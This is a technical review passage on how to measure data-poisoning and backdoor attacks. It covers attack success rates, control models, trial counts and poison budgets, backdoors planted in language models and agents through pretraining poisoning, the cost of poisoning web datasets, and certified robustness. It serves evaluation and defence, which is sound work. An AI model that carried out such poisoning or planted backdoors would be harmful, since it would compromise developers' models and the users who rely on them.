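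Geiping and colleagues prove that if the training gradient stays aligned with the gradient of the attacker's loss and the training steps are small enough, every step lowers that loss. The assumption that the alignment lasts is doubtful, because the attacker matches the gradients at one set of weights and the new network passes through many others. In the training run they display, the average alignment stayed positive throughout with the poison and was negative without it.

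Gradient matching also takes much less computation than MetaPoison. The paper estimates that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, while gradient matching took less than four hours. On an 18-layer network trained from scratch with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for a version using the feature collision objective.

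### What counts as one trial

Those rates come from ten cases, each with its own target and poisons, and eight newly trained networks per case. The eight networks in each case share the same target and poisoned data, so the 80 runs are not independent. On a smaller network, Geiping and colleagues report a success rate of 86.25% with a standard error of 9.4 points, whereas 80 independent trials would give a standard error of about 4. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid most of this problem by running 100 trials and drawing the target, the base images and one of ten saved models at random for each.

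Here too, the success rate depends on what counts as success. Geiping and colleagues uploaded one poisoned version of ImageNet to a Google service that trains models automatically. The attacker's label was the model's first choice for the target in one run out of five and among its top five choices in every run, so the success rate was 20% counting only first choices, or 100% counting the top five. A tester should also confirm that models trained on clean data classify the target correctly, since otherwise an ordinary error may be counted as a successful attack.

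### Backdoors

A backdoor test needs both the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger and the accuracy on inputs without it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a developer who pays a dishonest contractor to train a model. The contractor adds a small bright mark to copies of some training images and gives the copies wrong labels. In one test, a single bright pixel made an MNIST network classify more than 99% of the marked images as the next digit up. The network's error on unmarked images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network.

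Average accuracy on clean images can hide damage to one class. Gu and colleagues trained traffic-sign detectors to classify stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs. When the sticker was a picture of a bomb, the attack worked on 94.2% of stop signs, and average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%. But accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a developer who checked each class would probably notice.

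An outsider may need very little poisoned data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues added five altered photographs of one person, labelled as someone else, to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000. In all ten repetitions, the model identified new altered photographs of the first person as the second. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without the poison.

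A third useful figure for evaluating a defence is the share of triggered inputs that the model still assigns to their original class. *BackdoorBench* (2024) also reports this share and calls it "robust accuracy", although the term means something different in evasion tests. If a defence lowers ASR from 95% to 5% but the model labels only 60% of triggered inputs correctly, the attacker has lost control of the answer but can still cause errors.

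### Adversarial perturbations inside the poison

These early backdoors rely on wrong labels, which a person checking the data could spot. But if the attacker adds a patch to a picture of a dog and keeps the label "dog", the network can learn from the dog and ignore the patch. The *clean-label backdoor* attack that Schwarzschild and colleagues describe therefore starts with an evasion attack, which changes the picture within an L∞ budget to raise the loss for its true label. This makes the dog less useful for learning, and the attacker then adds the patch. The *hidden trigger* attack instead uses feature collision. It alters ordinary images until their features match those of images with the patch, so the patch never appears in the training data.

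Gradient matching resembles PGD even more closely. It starts from random changes, takes steps that follow the sign of a smoothed gradient, brings the changes back within the L∞ limit after each step and restarts eight times. As in PGD, the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, but the loss measures how the image would affect training.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that feature-collision poisoning is related to adversarial training. The poison can be a correctly labelled image of a dog, altered so that the network classifies it as a fish, which makes it an adversarial example. Training on it makes the network better at recognising altered dogs, but as a side effect the network misclassifies the target fish as a dog.

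### Three controls for a backdoor test

Suppose a paper reports a 95% ASR for a backdoor in a film-review classifier. The trigger is an archaic writing style and the target label is "positive". The tester rewrites 500 positive and 500 negative reviews in that style, and the poisoned model labels 950 of them positive. These are 495 of the positive reviews and 455 of the negative ones.

The 495 are correct answers, so the first correction is to exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. *BITE* (2022), for instance, defines ASR over the other classes only. Excluding those inputs lowers the rate to 455/500, or 91%. The correction is large here because half of the reviews are positive. With ten equally common classes, it would usually be below one percentage point.

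The second correction requires a model trained on the same data without the poison. Suppose that this model labels 300 of the 500 rewritten negative reviews positive, and that it mislabels 40 of them even before the rewriting. The 91% then has three parts:

| Source of the "positive" labels | Calculation | Share of negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 40/500 | 8% |
| The rewriting itself | (300 − 40)/500 | 52% |
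| The poisoning | (455 − 300)/500 | 31% |

The reported 95% has shrunk to 31 points. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, call this last figure the attack success rate difference:

ASRD = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the unpoisoned model|, on the same triggered inputs.

Their measurements show that such gaps occur in published attacks:

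| Trigger and task | ASR, unpoisoned | ASR, poisoned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetic style, hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.5 points |
| Biblical style, film reviews | 80.03% | 97.79% | 17.8 points |
| Sentence structure, film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.7 points |
| Sentence structure, offensive posts | 3.76% | 99.19% | 95.4 points |
| Inserted words, film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.1 points |

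All five attacks have an ordinary ASR of at least 90%, but poisoning contributes almost nothing to the first attack's rate. According to Shen and colleagues, the rewritten sentences fool clean models because some look unlike anything in the training data and others have changed in meaning, so the attacker's label is now correct.

The difference between the two rates can also make a backdoor look weaker than it is. With the biblical style, only about 20% of the inputs were left for the poisoning to change, and the gain of 17.8 points is 89% of those. Reporting both rates is better than reporting only the difference.

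This control is essential when the trigger is an adversarial perturbation. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) makes its triggers with ten steps of targeted PGD on a substitute network. Depending on the substitute, these triggers already worked on 41% to 76% of inputs to an unpoisoned classifier. Poisoning 1% of the training data raised this to 82–97%. Even a plain sticker can have some effect on an unpoisoned model. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, a yellow square lowered the unpoisoned detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and the backdoored detector's accuracy on the same images was 1.3%. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) measures both ASR and clean accuracy on both models, which covers every comparison a tester needs.

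The third control is to test inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it. If the model also responds to these, the developer can catch the backdoor more easily, and other people may set it off by accident. Chen and colleagues measured success "with a wrong key" and found 0% throughout, though such a test is informative only if the wrong key looks something like the right one. Their criterion was strict because they counted any wrong-key input that received the target label, whatever the model's confidence, but counted an ordinary success only if confidence exceeded 85%.

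*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used closer substitutes. It planted a backdoor in face-recognition models with a bandana as the trigger, then tested photographs of people wearing 26 other accessories. More than half of the accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. With sunglasses as the trigger, the average rate was 20%, and 14 of 15 other pairs of sunglasses never worked. The sunglasses backdoor was this specific because three people in the clean data happened to wear glasses. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 pairs worked every time. An attacker can deliberately make a backdoor this specific by adding correctly labelled pictures of objects similar to the trigger.

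Near-miss results need to be reported separately. *StepTrigger* (2026) tested a legged robot's planner with a backdoor triggered by the robot's contact sensor readings. The backdoor activated on 61 of 80 true triggers, 6 of 80 false triggers (the near misses) and 1 of 80 clean inputs. Pooling the last two groups gives a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, but the rate on near misses alone is 7.5%. The choice of near misses also matters. *CIS-BA* (2025) planted a backdoor that responds to the relative position of two objects in a video. It measured false-trigger rates of 0.47% to 3.92%. In the video it examined most closely, the errors came from positions just outside the limits that define the trigger, so a test with only distant positions would have missed them.

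### Label flipping and backdoors on the same models

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran both kinds of attack on the same three classifiers. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images each from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of pictures of clothing. For label flipping, they gave a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they added a white square of 3 by 3 pixels to the bottom right corner of the same share of images and labelled them as class 0. They measured ASR only on images from the other nine classes. These are the results at 20%:

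| Data and model | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, flipped labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 98.7% |
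| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.7% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 100% |

The backdoor attack success rate ranged from 96.7% to 100% across all the poisoning rates. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, except for the support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST, where it fell by 3.3 points. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have noticed label flipping in the two linear models and missed nearly all the backdoors.

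Gu and colleagues confirmed that the bottom right corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, which explains why the backdoor barely reduces accuracy on them. In a linear classifier, the weights on those nine pixels have no effect on an ordinary image, so training can make them large enough to force the answer "0" when the square appears without changing any other answer.

The two measures also rank the models differently. The random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, looks the most robust to label flipping, losing less than one point. However, its backdoor ASR was 100% in five of the six tests and 99.2% in the other.

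The smaller differences are unreliable because Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed and 2,000 test images. The margin of error for the forest's accuracy on MNIST is about 1 point, which is larger than any drop in its accuracy there. They also did not report how often the unpoisoned models chose class 0 for images with the white square, or test similar marks. The square is unlikely to produce a rate near 100% without poisoning, since it is in the corner and hides little of the picture, but running the unpoisoned models on the same images would have shown whether it does.

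## Designing a poisoning experiment

A poisoning test measures an attack together with a training procedure, because the same poison can succeed under one procedure and fail under another. The main evidence that results are this fragile comes from Schwarzschild and colleagues, who rebuilt the original tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers as faithfully as they could, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. The table gives success rates, mostly from 100 trials each. The *victim* is the model that learns from the poisoned data.

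| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt original test | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Ordinary optimiser and data augmentation | 51% | 19% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

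Every attack lost most of its success in at least one row. Two figures stayed the same only because the original tests already included the condition being changed. The convex polytope attack was originally tested on a ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor on an unfamiliar network.

### Choosing how to train the victim

The threat model should specify whether the developer trains the victim model from scratch or *fine-tunes* it, which means training an existing model further on new data. Fine-tuning often helps the attacker, especially if training updates only the last layer. But three of the four original tests fine-tuned models on images from the same dataset used to train them originally. This assumes an attacker who can alter the dataset only for the last few passes of training, which is hard to imagine in practice. When Schwarzschild and colleagues started from networks trained on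 CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, three of the attacks succeeded at most 25% of the time, while the convex polytope attack succeeded every time.

The choice of architecture mattered just as much. Feature collision and the hidden trigger attack had high baseline success rates because they were tested on variants of AlexNet, an older design that few developers would now choose. On a ResNet-18, their success rates fell to 4% and 18%.

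The next choices are the optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the weights, and *data augmentation*, which flips and crops training images at random. With augmentation, the network is seldom trained on a poisoned image exactly as the attacker designed it. The second row of the table combines augmentation with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for image classifiers. The success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%, or to 12% according to the paper's appendix. With augmentation and Adam, the optimiser in the original tests of these two attacks, the rates were 42% and 37%. Augmentation therefore seems to account for much of the fall. It also raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 87% to 95%, so hardly any developer would deploy a network trained without it.

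Test conditions also need care, because changing them can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. Flipping the target photograph left to right cut the success rate of the feature collision attack to 7% and that of the convex polytope attack to 40%. A tester concerned about a physical object, such as one particular car, should therefore try several photographs of it. For the hidden trigger attack, shrinking the trigger patch from 8 by 8 pixels to 3 by 3 cut the success rate from 69% to 20%.

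These low figures do not prove that ordinary training is a defence, because the attacker had not adapted the poison to it.

### A standard benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues defined fixed conditions for comparing attacks. The attacker may change each poison image by at most 8/255 and may poison 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, which is 25 of 2,500 images when the victim trains only the last layer and 500 of 50,000 when the victim trains from scratch. They test every attack on the same randomly chosen targets and base images. They average the from-scratch results over three network designs, only one of which the attacker knows.

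| Attack | Last layer only, known network | Last layer only, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope, a later attack | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The lowest success rates are barely distinguishable from having no attack. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy that spreads its errors evenly gives a random image one particular wrong label about 0.6% of the time. Gradient matching's 26% is much higher, but still far below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported with 1% of the training data poisoned.

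The ranking also depends on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has smaller images than ImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch runs and gradient matching in 32%. The attacker knew the victim's design in these runs, which may explain why bullseye polytope did so much better than on CIFAR-10. But with only 25 trials, the margin of error is nearly 20 points, too wide to tell which attack is stronger.

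Later benchmarks test language models and confirm that details of the poison matter. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests attacks that use ten poisoned examples to make a model mention a chosen entity, such as a place or a year, during a particular task. Averaged over 12 models, success ranged from 21% to 58% depending on the configuration, and examples that mentioned the entity five times were roughly twice as effective as those that mentioned it once. *PoisonBench* (2024) examined poison in the preference data that developers use to refine a model's answers. According to a summary by Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, even small shares of poison changed behaviour, and models often responded to variations of the trigger that were not in the training data.

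### Trials, seeds and cost

Each trial needs a newly trained model, because chance differences between training runs can determine whether the poison works, and testing a single model covers only one run.

When an attack targets a single image, each trained model counts as one trial, which either succeeds or fails. If the true success rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 trials, 18 with 30 and 31 with 10. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials. The original papers on convex polytope, feature collision and the hidden trigger attack used 50, 30 and 10 trials, respectively. Even with 100 trials, the baselines of 92%, 88% and 86% are too close to rank.

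A backdoor test yields more data per model, since the tester can try the trigger on many inputs, but this does not remove the need for more models. Suppose that he trains M models and tries n inputs on each. If the success rate varies between models with a standard deviation of s, and averages p, the standard error of the average is roughly

√( s²/M + p(1 − p)/(M × n) ).

If four models are each tested on 1,000 inputs, and the attack success rate averages 60% with a standard deviation of 30 points across models, the standard error of that average is 15 points. Testing each model on 10,000 inputs leaves the standard error at 15 points, while training 16 models halves it to 7.5.

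A poisoning attack's success rate can vary widely between runs. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model 161 times to plant a backdoor in its use of software tools. With one combination of poisoned and clean data, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so the variation could not be detected from the loss. In *PoisonForge*, by contrast, the standard deviation across three random selections of data stayed below 7 points. A tester can use a few pilot runs to find out whether the variation is large or small.

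The computing time needed to train large models limits how many trials researchers can run. Training one model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) took about nine hours on four nodes of H100 processors in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). A hundred trials would occupy the same machines for more than five weeks. Researchers can reduce the number of training runs by planting several backdoors in one model, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues did with five in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). But these backdoors share a training run, so they do not count as five independent trials.

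### Share or number of samples?

Most studies of image classifiers state the poison budget as a share of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether that is enough by poisoning 1% of datasets of different sizes:

| Poisoned images and dataset size | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
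| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

With the poisoned share of the training data held fixed, one attack went from almost always failing to almost always working, and another did nearly the reverse, so a percentage alone is not a usable budget. This experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned samples would be a better budget, because that number and the amount of clean data rose together. To separate their effects, the tester has to vary each while holding the other fixed.

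The realistic share of poisoned training data also depends on who the attacker is. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tests of outside attackers usually stay at or below 5%, since an outsider influences little of the data and has to avoid notice. Tests of a dishonest model builder can reasonably use any share up to 100%.

In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training a language model, even a small percentage of the data is a lot of text. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion *tokens* (words and word fragments), and 0.1% of that is 260 million. If attackers needed a fixed share of the data, larger models would be safer because they train on more of it.

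For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight configurations in total. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each configuration's training data and repeated each combination with three seeds, producing 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

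The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard amount of training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack, so it cannot be what determines success here. Each case had only three seeds, but all 24 models trained with 250 poisoned documents acquired the backdoor. If they were random draws from one population with a success rate below 88%, all 24 would acquire it less than 5% of the time.

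### Measuring success in a language model

Souly and colleagues first measured success by *perplexity*, which is high for improbable text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p over the tokens),

where p is the probability of each token given the text before it. A text whose tokens each have a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The researchers let each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. A rise of 50 corresponded to visibly degraded text, and with 250 or 500 documents the average rise exceeded 200. This measure works on a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. But an average does not reveal how often the attack succeeds. A rise of 200 on every prompt and a rise of 2,000 on one prompt in ten give the same result.

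A second set of experiments used a backdoor with a yes-or-no outcome, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. The researchers reported two measures besides ASR. Clean accuracy is here the share of texts without the trigger that stay in English, and *near-trigger accuracy* is the same share for texts with a similar but wrong trigger.

To save computation, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint halfway through. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and ASR again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. Putting many poisoned samples in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

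Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the language switch with an ASR above 80% after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number needed depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. On the 1,000-example dataset, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number from 20 to 90.

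### How far does the result reach?

The target behaviours were simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading models. The result makes attacks on leading models more plausible but does not show that 250 documents would be enough.

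Souly and colleagues also did not show that the backdoors survive everything a developer does after pretraining. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on a hundred German questions with English answers cut the switch's ASR to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what that behaviour is may not have any like them.

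*SilentCall* supports the main finding, that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, for a more complex behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and counted a backdoor as installed at an ASR of at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, whatever their share, and installation became common from about 1,000. The number required was roughly ten times what GPT-3.5-turbo had needed to learn its language switch.

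The share of poisoned examples still affected how selective the backdoor was. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors misfired on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a complex backdoor could survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining dataset, then used clean data for the later stages, which included training the models to use a command line. The backdoor made the finished agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, it succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. Models trained without the poison never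 produced the command.

A prompt counted as a success here if any of 32 attempts worked. If attempts were independent and all prompts equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8% per attempt would give a success rate of 92.7%. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who gets many tries, but it is not comparable with a single-attempt success rate.

For the largest model and a rarer kind of trigger, Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data. The backdoor then worked on 1.4% of prompts, down from 20.0% when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. This was still ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues used, so a few hundred documents are not enough for every behaviour. The comparison used only one seed for each amount of poison. Over three seeds, the same trigger averaged 10.5% at the full 0.1%, so the seed that gave 20.0% was better than average for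 the attacker.

Researchers have not settled whether larger models are generally more vulnerable to poisoning. Abbas and colleagues cite a study in which a 72-billion-parameter model learned backdoors more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' results. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when the attack had a subtler goal, making the model prefer one company over its competitor. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the preferences of both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion) shifted by about 19 percentage points before fine-tuning. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

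### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues report the result that is hardest to fit into any simple poisoning budget. They instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers in response to prompts that all included the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model had written without the instruction, from prompts with other names or no name, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training for just as many steps on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

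The share of poison did not predict the outcome either. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison and 0% with 100% poison.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model which sees only poisoned examples cannot tell whether the odd behaviour belongs to the trigger or to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger resolve the ambiguity. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

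1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76 if q = 1, but leaves it at 0.03 if the clean data is unrelated (q = 0).

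The effect also appeared in a small digit classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The patch then made the network classify other digits as 7 in 9.8% of cases. This rate rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, but fell to 6.2% when they added 9,000 clean images of other digits instead. The patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the extra images, so the clean data affected only how well the backdoor spread to new digits.

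This does not overturn the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, since the German backdoor still needed about 500 poisoned lists when there were 100,000 clean ones. But it does show that a tester cannot judge poison by training on it alone, and that a report should describe the clean data as well as give its size. In their fine-tuning tests on harmful requests, Souly and colleagues paired each poisoned example with a clean one of the same kind, which would have supplied the contrast from the start. The optimiser also mattered, since plain SGD never produced the German backdoor. The language-model experiments fine-tuned only two small models, so nobody yet knows whether pretraining behaves the same way.

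For an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse, a share may still be the right unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of poisoned and clean models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase approximately followed

C × (share of poison)^a,

with values of C and a that depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Each pair used the same amount of data, so the number of poisoned tokens rose in step with the share and the experiment alone cannot separate them. The theoretical argument is better evidence. Training minimises the average loss over the mixture, and with plenty of data, the best weights depend on the proportions of the mixture and not on its size.

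### Can an attacker place that much poison?

If a developer collects an image dataset by web search, 1% may be more of the data than an attacker could realistically poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the first 100 image results for each CIFAR-10 class and found that no single source supplied more than 14. An attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes.

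*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten very large datasets and concluded that an outsider could get chosen content into them. This is partly because many datasets do not exist as fixed copies, so what a developer downloads may differ from what the curators saw. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the paper estimated that poisoning 0.01% of one collection of about 400 million captioned images, or some 40,000 examples, would cost about $60. The 2023 paper reported no known real attack of this kind. It proposed checking that downloaded files are unchanged, and randomising or delaying the copying of editable sites so that moderators can undo malicious edits first.

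Text posted on the web may never reach a training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on someone else's web page would. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large public crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of one openly documented pipeline. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation.

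The estimate could be too high or too low because some sites block automated posting, the researchers posted nothing on real sites, and other developers filter differently. The comparison with 250 documents is too favourable to the attacker. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 pages with such comments would contain far less poison. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison that makes a model produce gibberish, but about two thirds of the false or slanted claims remained.

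## Comparing attack results with proved guarantees

An attack test can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. A *certificate* is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer to a particular input, so it supports a lower bound. The share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate is its *certified accuracy*. *LiST* (2026) puts the two bounds together:

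certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack breaks 200 of these, which leaves an accuracy of 60%, and a verification program certifies 400 as robust. True robust accuracy is then between 40% and 60%. A stronger attack might break some of the 200 images that were neither broken nor certified, and a better proof method might certify some. Both bounds must be computed for the same model, norm and perturbation budget.

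A certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a confidently wrong answer can be certified.

The two bounds can also be used to check each other. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that a certified model's accuracy under AutoAttack stayed above its certified accuracy at every budget, as it should. Checking image by image is stricter, because one successful attack on a certified image proves there is an error. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier whose code contained such errors. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that distance existed for an even larger share.

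### Exact and relaxed verification

For a linear classifier, a certificate is the size of the score divided by the L2 length of the weights. The four-pixel classifier gave its image a score of 0.15, and its weights have an L2 length of 2.74, so no perturbation with an L2 size below 0.15/2.74 ≈ 0.055 can change the classification.

For a neural network, an *exact* verifier either proves that an input is robust or produces a counterexample. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. A *relaxed* verifier is faster. It computes a range that is sure to contain every score the network could give for any perturbation within the budget, and certifies the input if the correct label scores highest throughout that range. Otherwise it returns "unknown", even if the input is robust.

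For example, suppose two neurons both copy a pixel that can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, and the score is the first neuron minus the second plus 0.1. The two neurons are always equal, so the score is always 0.1. But a verifier that tracks each neuron's range separately has to allow for the first being 0.4 while the second is 0.6, or the reverse. It therefore calculates a range of −0.1 to 0.3 and cannot certify that the score is positive.

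Modern verifiers combine the two approaches by splitting the problem into smaller cases when the relaxed range is too wide. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the yearly competition in which researchers compare these programs.

Another approach is to design the network so that certificates are easy to compute. The *Lipschitz constant* of a network is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. If designers keep this constant at or below a known value K, the L2 distance

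(highest score − second-highest score) / (K × √2)

is a certificate, and computing it takes one forward pass. A large gap between the scores proves nothing if K is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's gap fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with K = 1 had a certified distance of 0.24 on the same image.

### Randomised smoothing

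In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use *randomised smoothing* to build a new classifier from the answers of an existing one, the base classifier. The method requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the base classifier's most common answer across these copies.

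Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer to every altered input within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of that size could move one value by 163 grey levels, or a thousand values by 5 levels each.

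In the proof, an attacker moves the input by a distance d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among base classifiers that answer A on 90% of the original copies, the one that loses the most of those answers has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. For that classifier, the probability of A falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 lowers the probability to 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, at which point the answer can change. Any other base classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as high a probability of A. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

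The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who certifies a model this way and then deploys the base network without the noise has no guarantee.

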